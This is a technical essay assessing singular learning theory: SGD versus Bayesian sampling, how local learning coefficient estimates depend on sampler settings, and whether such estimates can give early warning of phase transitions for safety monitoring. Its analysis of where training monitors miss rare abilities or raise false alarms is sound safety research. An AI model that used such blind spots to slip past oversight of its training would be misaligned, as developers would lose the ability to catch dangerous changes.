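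The two-parameter experiments in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* showed the same contrast. With the loss (w₁²+w₂²)²w₁², every point on the line w₁ = 0 has zero loss, and the origin is the most singular. SGD has noise across the line in this case, and it drifted toward the origin, slowing down as it approached. Changing the last factor to w₁⁴ removes the noise everywhere on the line, and SGD stopped on the line. This second result conflicts with SLT less than it appears to, because the line and the origin both have λ = 1/4 and differ only in multiplicity, so the posterior itself moves to the origin very slowly.

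The same kind of noise changes Larsson's example. Suppose a model with Q = x₁²x₂ starts on the x₁-axis at x₁ = 1, where the noise in x₂ is as strong as in Larsson's example. The fluctuations of x₂ still push x₁ toward zero, but the noise weakens as x₁ shrinks, so the average drift is proportional to −x₁³ instead of −1/x₁. If the noise is weak, x₁ takes about 50 times as long to get from 1 to 0.1 as it takes to reach the origin with equal noise, and it never reaches zero. A run that started on the x₂-axis would not move.

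These models are far simpler than neural networks, and large language models are usually not trained to convergence. But *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) reports a similar tendency in deep networks, where SGD often leads to simpler subnetworks in which some neurons have vanished or duplicate others. In the tanh networks described earlier, parameters with this kind of redundancy are the singular ones. So SGD can favor singular solutions, as the posterior does, without reaching them with the same probabilities.

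### Adam, schedules and reinforcement learning

Developers of large language models mostly use Adam or similar optimisers instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each parameter's step by a running measure of the size of that parameter's recent gradients, which changes both the path and the noise. Mingard and colleagues found that Adam's probabilities still correlated well with the Bayesian ones for handwritten digits. But its average test error rose from 1.13 per cent with batches of 32 to 2.67 per cent with batches of 512. The posterior does not depend on batch size, so it cannot account for that difference.

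*Almost Bayesian* describes Adam less well than SGD. When TinyStories-1M was trained further with Adam, its spectral dimension was 36.6, although it should not have exceeded λ, which was 32.05. In tests on handwritten digits, the distance the weights travelled correlated strongly with λ under SGD but not under Adam. Averaged over various settings, Adam's solutions had an estimated λ of 3.1 and a test accuracy of 90.4 per cent, compared with 12.5 and 94.1 per cent for SGD. The estimates of λ varied widely between runs for both optimisers, but the averages do not support the idea that a lower λ means better predictions across optimisers. Hennick and De Baerdemacker suggest that Adam in effect measures distance differently, so the geometry relevant to it may have different singularities.

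Developers also change the learning rate during training, usually lowering it toward the end. In the idealised case, the temperature is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the rate a hundredfold makes the target distribution a hundred times colder and the network's steps a hundred times smaller. The network may never reach that distribution, in which case its final weights depend on the whole schedule. A long early period at a high learning rate helps generalisation, and *Stochastic Collapse* attributes this to the stronger noise having more time to simplify the network. A posterior calculated from the data and the prior does not account for the schedule.

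For reinforcement learning, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* defines an idealised posterior over policies (rules for choosing actions), in which a policy's weight falls exponentially with its estimated regret. The method estimates regret from episodes that other policies produced, reweighting each episode by how much more or less likely it is under the policy being evaluated than under the one that produced it. The local learning coefficient of the regret governs where this posterior concentrates, provided the model includes an optimal policy and some further conditions hold.

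The theorem does not cover training by gradient descent, so Chris Elliott and colleagues tested whether its predictions hold for such training in a small grid world. An agent looked for cheese, which lay in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left at random, then headed reliably for the corner region, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. At each change, the regret fell sharply and the estimated coefficient rose, as the theory predicts. This is limited evidence for the theory, because many other theories of learning would also predict simple policies before complex ones. The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent, but in real training each policy results from earlier episodes.

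### What carries over to a guarantee

Skalse, a co-author of the 2020 experiment, argued in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that SGD is similar enough to Bayesian sampling that the difference is not a significant objection to SLT. Vaintrob disagreed in the comments, writing that the distinction matters much more than many people realise, and gave the example of modular addition, where a network that could learn the general rule sometimes memorises the examples instead. Skalse replied that memorising solutions also have some posterior weight, and asked whether SGD finds them much more often than that weight predicts, which an experiment could test.

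Murfet expects the gap between SGD and Bayesian sampling to look less profound in time. He wrote in 2026 that some of the proposed direct links between them are false, but that the posterior probabilities of regions will turn out to govern the statistics of SGD runs to a significant degree. He added that this work has yet to be done. The results with clean labels support his view, while those with random labels support Vaintrob's.

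A guarantee needs a limit on how much more likely SGD is than the posterior to produce any given set of networks. Suppose the posterior gives a probability of one in a billion to networks that would cause some specified harm. If the ratio were never more than ten, SGD would produce a harmful network in at most one run in 100 million. But if we know only that the two agree on 97.7 per cent of runs, harmful networks could make up the other 2.3 per cent. None of the results above gives a limit on this ratio, and experiments alone cannot supply one, because the harmful outcomes are too rare to appear in them.

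Recent experimental work avoids the problem by using the posterior only locally. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) places a bell-shaped prior around a point that training has reached and studies the resulting posterior as a "local Bayesian model". This model makes sense however training reached that point, so measurements of the local geometry don't require SGD to behave like a Bayesian learner, although predictions about which region training will reach still do.

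One could also try to prove a PAC-Bayes bound for networks drawn at random from this local posterior. The prior depends on the training data, so the bound would need fresh examples. It would cover average error on the distribution those examples came from, which a developer can already bound without SLT by testing the trained network on fresh examples. With a million of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives the network's error rate to within 0.14 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence.

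## What estimates of the local learning coefficient measure

Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a trained network regardless of how it was trained, but they have to choose half a dozen sampler settings that affect the result.

### The estimator

The method that Lau and colleagues introduced uses the volume law to relate λ to a weighted average of the excess loss. If the volume of parameter settings with an excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, then the amount of parameter space with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). When each setting with excess loss ε has weight exp(−τε), for a positive number τ, the weighted average of the excess loss is λ/τ. Multiplying this average by τ gives λ for any choice of τ.

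To apply this to a network, a program samples settings near the trained parameters w* from a tempered posterior. Here τ = nβ, where n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature. A Gaussian prior centred on w* keeps the samples close. Ideally, the program visits each setting w with a frequency proportional to

exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²)

where γ is the strength of the pull toward w*. The steps are:

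1. Start at w* and record the training loss there.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a random batch of examples. Move the parameters a short step downhill, pull them slightly back toward w*, and add a little random noise to each. This is SGLD, or stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.
3. Record the loss on the batch, and repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps.
4. Discard the early steps, average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

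With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000, so an average rise in loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of 72.

### Choosing the settings

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n because Watanabe proved that, at this value, the average of nLₙ over the posterior matches the free energy in its leading terms as n grows. No similar theorem supports the other settings.

If the pull γ is too weak, the samples can drift into a region with a lower loss than w*. If it is too strong, the Gaussian outweighs the loss, and the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. Lau and colleagues recommend setting γ between 1 and 10 for difficult cases.

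They consider the step size the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler does not spread out enough and the estimate is too low. If they are too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate is too high or diverges. They check the step size with a test from a related sampling method that rejects steps with too much numerical error, and recommend a size at which 90 to 95 per cent of steps would pass. In a small network studied in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a badly chosen step size could make the sampler drop from one solution to another with a lower loss. Smaller steps helped but required longer runs.

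The sampler has to run until the recorded loss stops rising, because even a slow rise can mean that the estimate is seriously low. A flat loss trace does not prove that the run was long enough, since in a direction that the loss leaves free, the Gaussian pull takes about 1/(ηγ) steps to have its full effect, where η is the step size. For their largest test networks, Lau and colleagues used η = 0.00000002 and γ = 1, so the pull would have needed about 50 million steps, but they ran the sampler for 50,000. By then, the samples would have spread by about 0.03 in a free direction, while the Gaussian allows a spread of 1. The size of the region they explored therefore depended on the step size and the length of the run, and hardly at all on γ.

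Researchers mostly choose sampling settings by trial and error. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* tested a range of step sizes, nβ and γ on several checkpoints (saved copies of the network from different points in training), and used longer runs or larger batches if no combination worked. In 2026, William Snell and colleagues released version 2.0 of DevInterp, Timaeus's software for this kind of sampling. Software makes the procedure easier to repeat, but a stable, repeatable run can still give the wrong coefficient.

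### Three curvatures and a search radius

The effect of the settings is easiest to see when the loss is an exact quadratic bowl. Take one direction x with curvature μ, so that the excess loss is μx²/2. Let r be the width of the Gaussian prior, so that γ = 1/r². The sampling density is then proportional to exp(−(τμ + 1/r²)x²/2), which is a bell curve with variance r²/(1 + τr²μ). The average excess loss is μ/2 times this variance. Multiplying by τ and adding up all the directions gives

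estimate = ½ Σ τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ)

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) points out that this is half the effective number of well-determined parameters that David MacKay defined in 1992. A direction contributes nearly 1/2 if its product τr²μ is far above 1, and almost nothing if the product is far below 1.

Suppose three directions have products of 100, 1 and 0.01. They contribute 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005, so the estimate is 0.75. If r² is 100 times larger, the products become 10,000, 100 and 1, and the estimate is about 1.25. The true coefficient is 1.5 in both cases, because all three directions have some curvature. Widening the search region raises the estimate, although it can never raise the true coefficient, as *Almost Bayesian* explains.

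Increasing r² further would bring the estimate arbitrarily close to 1.5, but only because this bowl has the same shape at every distance. In a real network, a wider search eventually reaches weights where the loss is no longer quadratic or the network computes a different function.

The estimate would stay nearly constant over a range of scales if the curvatures fell into two groups, one large and one practically zero. Ji and colleagues calculated the curvatures for each attention head and feed-forward block in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, and found no gap separating two such groups. As τr² increased from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the quadratic formula's value grew about sixteenfold, roughly as (τr²)^0.6.

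Small networks behave similarly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* estimated the LLC of one trained model many times, changing only the sampler, and found a log-linear relationship between the estimate and γ at every step size tried. The paper attributes this to the growth in parameter volume as the sampler becomes less confined. The quadratic formula may provide a simpler explanation. If curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in r² adds the same amount to the estimate, even without a singularity.

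### Networks that are not at a minimum

The theory defines the LLC at a local minimum of the population loss, so *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* interprets the estimate as an approximation to the LLC only near a minimum. Trained networks are often not near one. Developers of large language models usually stop training before the loss has converged, and researchers who track the estimate through training also apply it at checkpoints where the loss is still falling quickly.

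The resulting error can be large because the estimator multiplies every difference in loss by nβ. If the loss at w* is δ higher than at a nearby minimum, and the sampler finds that minimum and explores the region around it correctly, the estimate is λ − nβδ. With nβ = 72,000 and δ = 0.001, a true coefficient of λ = 100 gives an estimate of 28.

If δ is larger, the estimate is negative, which at least makes the problem visible. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a negative value means the sampler visited a substantial region with a lower loss than w*, so w* was not a minimum. In experiments on an image network, Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and unstable runs by hand, and report that these were rare. That check would not have caught an estimate that was positive but too low, such as 28 in place of 100.

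In 2019, Imai proposed an estimator that uses the variance of the loss, which avoids subtracting the loss at w*. Under the volume law, the variance of the loss across the samples is λ/τ², so multiplying it by τ² also gives λ. But *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that this estimator does not solve the problem of measuring on a slope. If the loss is linear with slope g, the original estimator gives −τ²r²g² and the variance estimator gives +τ²r²g². With τ = 1,000, r = 1 and g = 0.01, the estimates are −100 and +100. Doubling the search radius r makes them −400 and +400.

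The variance estimator also includes noise from the batches, because even a fixed network's loss varies from one batch to the next. Cai evaluated each sampled network on several batches to measure this noise and subtract it. In five small networks learning to recognise handwritten digits, the noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40 (after 40 passes through the training data). The corrected estimates fell until partway through training and then rose. The uncorrected estimates fell between epochs 40 and 100 in all five runs, which hid the rise.

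### Calibration against known values

The best evidence for the estimator comes from deep linear networks, whose learning coefficients Aoyagi had calculated. Lau and colleagues generated random networks with between about 1,000 and 100 million parameters, gave about half of the weight matrices a randomly chosen rank, and used each network to produce its own training data. Their estimates agreed closely with Aoyagi's formula at all sizes. The agreement held when they trained networks with SGD and took the estimate at the solution SGD found instead of at the parameters that had generated the data.

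This was a real test, because λ in these networks can be far below half the number of parameters. But the conditions were favourable, because the network could represent the true function exactly and the data contained almost no noise. If the true matrix has a rank of 10, all its other singular values are exactly zero, so there is no question of whether a very small one counts. A trained language model has no such clean division, which was one of Vaintrob's objections to applying the large-sample theory. Lau and colleagues also note that Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among the perfect solutions, while they measured the LLC at one solution, and nobody has proved that the two values are equal.

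*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) extended the comparison to five sampling algorithms, again on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate algorithm was a version of SGLD that adjusts each parameter's step size much as Adam does. Many researchers now use this version.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also explain why nobody has proved that these samplers work. The usual convergence proofs require the gradient to grow no faster than linearly with distance from the minimum. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the gradient grows faster than that. For example, if the loss is w⁴ and the step size times τ is 0.01, each step changes w by −0.02w³, ignoring noise and any Gaussian pull. A sampler that reaches w = 11 then jumps to about −16, then to 61, then to −4,390. In practice, the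 samplers still give good local estimates, and Hitchcock and Hoogland call explaining this an open theoretical problem.

The weekend project on modular addition by Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery (then Nina Rimsky) tested the estimator on a nonlinear network. Aoyagi's formula does not cover such a network, so the project checked whether estimates behave as the theory predicts, and it could have missed a constant error in all of them. Results from different experiments may not share a scale. For example, the experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) used step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 and runs of 400 to 2,000 steps.

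### Estimates for billion-parameter models

Researchers have had to check LLC estimates for large language models indirectly. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at many points in training. They then compressed each checkpoint by rounding its weights to a limited number of values, and found the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. For much of training, this number increased linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98.

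So the estimate tracks something real about these models, but the evidence is weaker than an R² of 0.98 suggests. The fits leave out checkpoints outside the linear range. Both quantities also mostly rise during training, and any two quantities that do so steadily will be strongly correlated.

The size of the estimates is harder to defend. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that values in the hundreds are unrealistic for models with millions to billions of parameters. Their theory relates the LLC to the number of bits needed to store each weight. For an LLC of 500, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the leading term in that relation is less than a millionth of a bit per weight.

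The temperature explains part of this. Sampling was unstable at β = 1/log n, so Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, the value that rule would give for about 150 examples. At this setting, an estimate of 100 means the average loss rose by 3.3. If this is the usual loss per token (a token is a word or part of a word), the sampled networks typically gave the correct next token about 1/28 of the probability that the trained model gave it. The LLC concerns weights that perform almost as well as the trained ones, but this rise is more than six times the tolerance of 0.5 in the compression test. The samples therefore describe a wide area in which the model no longer works properly. Ji and colleagues measured the displacement directly in Pythia-1B and found that standard sampling settings moved each weight by several times its typical size.

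The runs were also short. Four samplers each took 200 steps for the smaller models and 100 for those with at least a billion parameters. Even so, one estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings, and hypothesize that temperature does not distort those comparisons.

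### Three ways to read the number

If an estimate equaled the true LLC and the other conditions held, one could use it in Watanabe's formulas to compare the posterior weights of two regions or to predict average error. The closest the theory comes to an error bar is Lau and colleagues' expansion, which implies that even with a perfect sampler, the estimate has a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)). For λ = 100, this is about 1.9 with a million examples and still 1.3 with a trillion. The expansion also includes a bounded term divided by log n. Nobody knows how large the bounded term is for a large network, but a value of 1,000 would shift the estimate by 72 at a million examples.

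Watanabe's theorem, as Hitchcock and Hoogland state it, requires samples from a closed and bounded neighbourhood. The Gaussian prior does not confine samples to one, so the theorem does not cover it. Lau and colleagues only conjecture that the Gaussian version has the same coefficient, under conditions on γ that remain to be worked out.

Using the quadratic formula, the estimate can be read more modestly as half the number of directions with a curvature above about 1/(τr²). This count depends on the scale, but it can show whether random changes of a given size damage one checkpoint more than another, which matters for compression. Where the loss is quadratic, researchers can also check the count against the curvatures. Ji and colleagues found that when they changed one component's weights by about 2.5 per cent of their typical size, the quadratic approximation predicted the average rise in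 loss with a median error of 0.04 per cent. That accuracy does not carry over to ordinary SGLD runs, which go much further from the trained weights. Researchers also cannot use the count in Watanabe's formulas, because a different search radius would give a different prediction for the same network.

The third reading comes from physics, where a system's heat capacity is the rate at which its average energy rises with temperature. If we treat the loss as energy and 1/τ as temperature, the heat capacity is exactly τ² times the variance of the loss. This holds for any network and any settings, whether or not w* is a minimum. Under the volume law, the average excess loss is λ times the temperature, so the heat capacity equals λ, and the average and variance estimators agree.

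At a finite scale, the standard estimate and the heat capacity can differ. In the example with three curvatures, the heat capacity is ½ Σ (τr²μ/(1 + τr²μ))², which is 0.62 with the smaller search region and 1.12 with the larger one, while the standard estimator gives 0.75 and 1.25. The standard estimate is strictly a heat capacity only if the average excess loss is proportional to temperature. A correctly measured heat capacity predicts how the average loss of the sampled networks would respond to a small change in temperature. Using it to predict how the trained network will perform on new data would require a further argument.

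Cai proves that the noise correction gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the loss for the settings a sampler visited, even if the sampler has not converged. But the proof does not show that those settings represent the local posterior. Agreement between several samplers is not enough to establish that, because they can all stop too early and give the same wrong answer. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* adds that convergence is hard to judge without a known value to compare with.

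No published error bar for any of the three readings holds for a frontier model. The largest models that Ji and colleagues list in this literature have 6.9 and 9 billion parameters, and nobody knows the true coefficient of either. The estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because a strong pull, small steps, a short run and a starting point above the minimum all reduce it. In Watanabe's formula, a low λ means a low error on new data, so a safety argument that used the estimate would tend to be too optimistic.

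A constant error would be acceptable for monitoring, which only requires comparing a network with its earlier checkpoints. But the error depends on the range of curvatures and on how far the network is from a minimum, and both change during training. The estimate could therefore jump even when the LLC stays the same.

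## Whether phase transitions in training can be detected in time

The fourth premise is that changes in the local learning coefficient (LLC) mark the changes in a network that matter. Developers can test only the checkpoints they have saved, and must extrapolate to the rest of the run. John Wentworth argued that transitions are worth watching because extrapolation works while a network changes slowly and fails when it changes abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, similarly says that scaling laws predict a model's overall loss before training starts, but phase transitions break this kind of extrapolation for individual capabilities. If developers could reliably detect transitions, they could concentrate their safety tests around them and trust older results between transitions.

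### Two kinds of transition in one small network

A Bayesian phase transition happens in the posterior as the number of examples grows, whereas a dynamical phase transition is a rapid change in a single network during training. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues found both in a network with only 18 parameters.

The network receives six numbers, only one of which is nonzero at a time. It compresses them into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct the original six. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Each of the six features has a bias and an arrow in the plane, given by two weights. In the solutions that matter most, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A 6-gon represents all six features, while a 5-gon represents five, and the network always outputs zero for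 the sixth.

The 6-gon has a lower loss than the 5-gon (0.048 against 0.069) but a higher learning coefficient (8.5 against 7). In the 5-gon, the two weights and the bias of the unused feature are free, and each of these three parameters lowers the coefficient by 1/2. The free energy formula predicts that the posterior will move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different data sizes, they saw this Bayesian transition between 600 and 700 examples. With fewer than about 400 examples, they could not classify the samples reliably, so the agreement with the formula in that range is weak evidence.

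Chen and colleagues then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. The loss stayed flat for long stretches, at levels that matched the known losses of particular polygons, and dropped suddenly in between. In one sequence of transitions, the network went from a 4-gon to the 5-gon, and then to a variant of the 5-gon that always outputs 1/12 for the sixth feature, its average value, instead of zero. Each drop in loss came with a rise in the estimated LLC, a pattern they call opposing staircases. Some of the LLC estimates were negative, but they were still in the right order. The main runs started close to a high-loss 4-gon to make transitions easy to see, so they don't show how common transitions are in ordinary training.

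No SGD run jumped from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although this was the clearest transition in the posterior. The variant that SGD reached has the same coefficient as the 6-gon and a higher loss, so the leading terms of the formula never favour it over the 6-gon. Chen and colleagues note that a transition in the posterior may have no counterpart in training if the two regions are far apart or a high barrier separates them. They therefore propose a link in one direction only, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior makes the same jump at some number of examples. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the transitions they saw, and was inconclusive for those two.

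Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not let us predict when a jump will happen. Grokking, for example, happens on a fixed data set, so the number of examples never passes a critical size during training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore uses the LLC to rank the memorising and generalising solutions, and leaves the timing of the switch to the optimiser's dynamics.

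*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested whether free energy could predict when transitions occur. Anish Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked, and compared the logarithm of the waiting time with the change in free energy. The slope had the predicted sign, but the fit was weak. In the toy model of superposition, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to identify transitions. Even a perfect fit would not have provided advance warning, because the calculation uses the free energy after the transition.

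### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the estimated LLC in two larger networks. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters, trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context. Each input was a series of points from a new random linear function, and the network had to predict the next value from the points so far.

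They estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever its slope against log training time was close to zero. This gave five stages for each network. They then looked for matching changes in behaviour or structure.

| Stage | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To step 900: predicts the next token from the current one alone | To step 1,000: ignores the earlier points and predicts roughly zero |
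| 2 | To step 6,500: learns common sequences of three or four tokens | To step 40,000: learns to use the earlier points |
| 3 | To step 8,500: forms heads that attend to the previous token | To step 126,000: gets worse on unusually large inputs |
| 4 | To step 17,000: forms induction heads | To step 320,000: continues to get worse on them |
| 5 | No change found | No change found |

Heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. It relies on a head that attends to the previous token, so the language model formed two parts of one mechanism in the third and fourth stages of its training.

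The regression model is the better example for safety. In its third and fourth stages, its predictions for typical inputs kept improving while those for unusually large inputs got worse. A developer who watched only the ordinary test loss would have seen steady progress. The estimated LLC fell substantially over the same period, as many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues also tried standard curvature measures, but these did not show clear boundaries between stages.

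The theory doesn't predict such a fall in the LLC. In a Bayesian transition, the loss goes down and the LLC goes up. If both went down, the leading terms would favour the later solution over the earlier one at every number of examples, so the posterior would not switch between them. The LLC also fell in the language model's third stage. Hoogland and colleagues leave a full account of these stages as an open problem.

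Some changes did not produce a stage boundary of their own. The heads that later formed the induction mechanism began to work together during the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. In the regression model, the embeddings (the vectors that represent inputs) began to collapse into fewer dimensions near the end of the second stage. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes to stand out in the LLC curve.

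Similar stages appeared when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, so the boundaries were not an accident of one run. But they looked for matching changes only after finding the boundaries, and with enough measures to choose from, they might also have found some matches for arbitrary boundaries. The method also worked only in retrospect, because a low point in a curve can be recognised only after the curve has started to rise again. The boundary at step 8,500 was such a low point, and the induction heads formed over the next 8,500 steps. A live monitor that detected the rise quickly could have given useful warning, but the experiment did not include one.

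### Reinforcement learning and larger models

The agent in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which learns to find cheese in a grid, has unusually distinct phases. In 25 runs, the estimated LLC averaged 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, with standard deviations of 6, 47 and 85. If the readings in each phase are normally distributed, a threshold of 210 between the second and third phases would misclassify about 4 per cent of second-phase readings and 8 per cent of third-phase readings, which are reasonable error rates. However, the same transitions were visible in the regret, so the LLC was not needed to detect them.

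In every run, the estimate also drifted down late in the third phase, while the policy hardly changed. Chris Elliott and colleagues attribute this to SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy. A monitor that reacted to any large movement of the estimate could raise a false alarm there. With some training settings, the agent skipped the second phase, so a developer could not have relied on the phases seen in earlier runs to predict what came next.

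The evidence from a larger language model is less clear. Ji and colleagues followed Pythia-1B through 154 checkpoints on a task of choosing the right closing bracket in a nested sequence. The model learned this gradually and only in part, reaching 59.5 per cent accuracy with four types of bracket. By disabling and altering components, the researchers identified 26 attention heads and feed-forward blocks that account for most of the model's performance on the task. They then compared changes in each component's importance with changes in a version of its LLC estimate that counts the directions in which the weights matter.

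The median correlation between the two was 0.47 for the 118 components outside this circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a component already in the circuit mostly grows stronger along directions that mattered before. The true LLC would not reflect this growth either, because constant factors do not affect it.

A component's total curvature did track its growth in importance, with a median correlation of 0.51 between changes in the two. But replacing each component's own importance with the typical trend across the model gave 0.50, so most of this signal was not specific to any component. The ordinary sampling estimate, which moves the weights far from their trained values, did track one internal development, how well the model represented the distance to the last unclosed bracket (correlation 0.46). No local measure did, so the useful signal in this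 case came from outside the region that the theory describes.

### What a warning system needs

A warning must come early enough for someone to act on it. According to Barez and colleagues, the evidence for the local learning coefficient (LLC) is largely retrospective, because researchers match transitions to known events after training, and nobody has shown that the LLC can predict a transition before it happens.

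*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) provides a model for such a test, although it does not use the LLC. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and forecast when each would learn to copy repeated sequences by induction. The warning signal was the formation of an attention head that attends to the previous token, which came a median of 975 steps before the ability, or about 15 per cent of the run. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

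Howe then held the forecasting rule fixed and applied it once to new networks. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all 10 runs with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language.

To measure false alarms, Howe trained 15 networks that could not learn induction, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself. The alarm went off in all 10 runs where induction was impossible, so the obvious controls had made it look much more reliable than it was. Requiring a behavioural sign of copying at the same checkpoint removed these false alarms.

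Several other detectors aim to predict grokking, and their error rates vary widely. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that a geometric signal rose before the network generalised in 11 of 13 runs. Only one of the 13 runs failed to grok, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms. The detector in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) detected 4 of 5 grokking runs but also gave false alarms in 6 of 12 runs that did not grok. On another set of seeds, it detected none of the grokking runs.

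*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tried 63 combinations of signal, time window and threshold on one type of network. Only one, based on the size of the gradient, gave early warning in all 15 grokking runs without a false alarm in five runs that could not generalise. With a shorter window, the same signal produced false alarms in all five. The paper calls the result exploratory because it tried so many combinations.

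Even a monitor with good error rates can raise mostly false alarms if dangerous changes are rare. Suppose one checkpoint in 200 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and 5 per cent of harmless ones. Per 200 checkpoints, it raises on average 0.95 true alarms and 9.95 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. For half of them to be real, it would have to flag only about 0.5 per cent of harmless checkpoints.

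A monitor could still help developers decide where to run more expensive tests if 9 per cent of its alarms were real, since they would examine about 11 checkpoints instead of 200. Such an alarm would not justify abandoning a costly training run. If developers tested only the flagged checkpoints, they would miss the dangerous one 5 per cent of the time.

The monitor also needs data on which the dangerous ability affects the loss. Suppose an ability lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a million. If the sampler destroys the ability, the average loss rises by 0.000002. The LLC estimate multiplies this rise by nβ. With nβ = 72,000, the standard value for a million examples, the estimate increases by 0.14. With nβ = 30, the value that Urdshals and colleagues used for the Pythia models, it increases by 0.00006, while the estimates themselves run into the hundreds. Both increases would be too small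 to reveal the ability.

Measuring the loss on text that calls for a rare ability would reveal that ability, but someone would have to know what to look for. Hoogland and colleagues present the LLC as a way to detect changes without understanding them in advance, but this advantage largely disappears for rare abilities.

A network trained on general text also may not be near a minimum of the loss on specialised text, and the standard estimator can be badly wrong away from a minimum. Ji and colleagues avoided this by measuring how far the altered network's predictions diverged from the original checkpoint's. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is always a minimum.

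Finally, developers need to know whether a change is harmful. In its second phase, the cheese-seeking agent took the cheese only if it was on the way to the corner. Elliott and colleagues point out that if training had stopped there, a designer who wanted the agent to seek cheese might have called it misaligned. The next transition corrected the problem. The estimated LLC rose both when the agent adopted the unwanted behaviour and when it abandoned it, so the direction of the change did not show which transition was harmful.

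### Abilities that develop gradually

A capability can also seem to appear suddenly when the network has changed only gradually, without a phase transition. Suppose a harmful task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model's reliability on each step improves steadily during training. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task about 1 per cent of the time when its reliability on each step is 80 per cent, 36 per cent of the time at 95 per cent, and 82 per cent of the time at 99 per cent.

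Barez and colleagues report that this kind of explanation accounts for some apparently sudden abilities but not all, since sharp changes also occur in continuous measures and internal representations. They also describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads developed gradually and their combined effect produced a sharp transition in behaviour, even though no single component changed abruptly.

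The example also limits Wentworth's argument. A developer who extrapolated the success rate on the whole task from early checkpoints would be badly wrong, even though the network never went through a transition. Extrapolating the reliability of each step would work. So the absence of a transition is reassuring only if the developer tracks a quantity that changes smoothly and knows how it relates to the harm.

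A change that develops gradually inside a network can give developers more time to act. When networks grok modular addition, the part that computes the general rule grows during the long plateau before test accuracy rises. Researchers can track this growth, but they designed the measures for it by studying the finished mechanism and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. To use such a measure as a warning, a developer would need to do more than detect abrupt changes in the LLC. They would have to know the mechanism in advance and decide how much growth is too much.

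### A test that could establish error rates

Transition detection with the LLC is not yet a diagnostic, because nobody has established its error rates for a dangerous ability. To measure them, researchers would have to fix the sampler settings, the smoothing and the alarm rule before training the test networks. They would then train many networks that acquire a specified ability, some suddenly and some gradually, and many that cannot acquire it. Some networks in the second group should develop similar internal structures for other reasons, as in Howe's second language. The monitor would have to run during training, without using later checkpoints, and the researchers would record how much notice each alarm gave. They would also need to compare the monitor with the training loss and with direct tests of the ability. If these worked equally well, there would be little reason to spend compute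 on LLC sampling.

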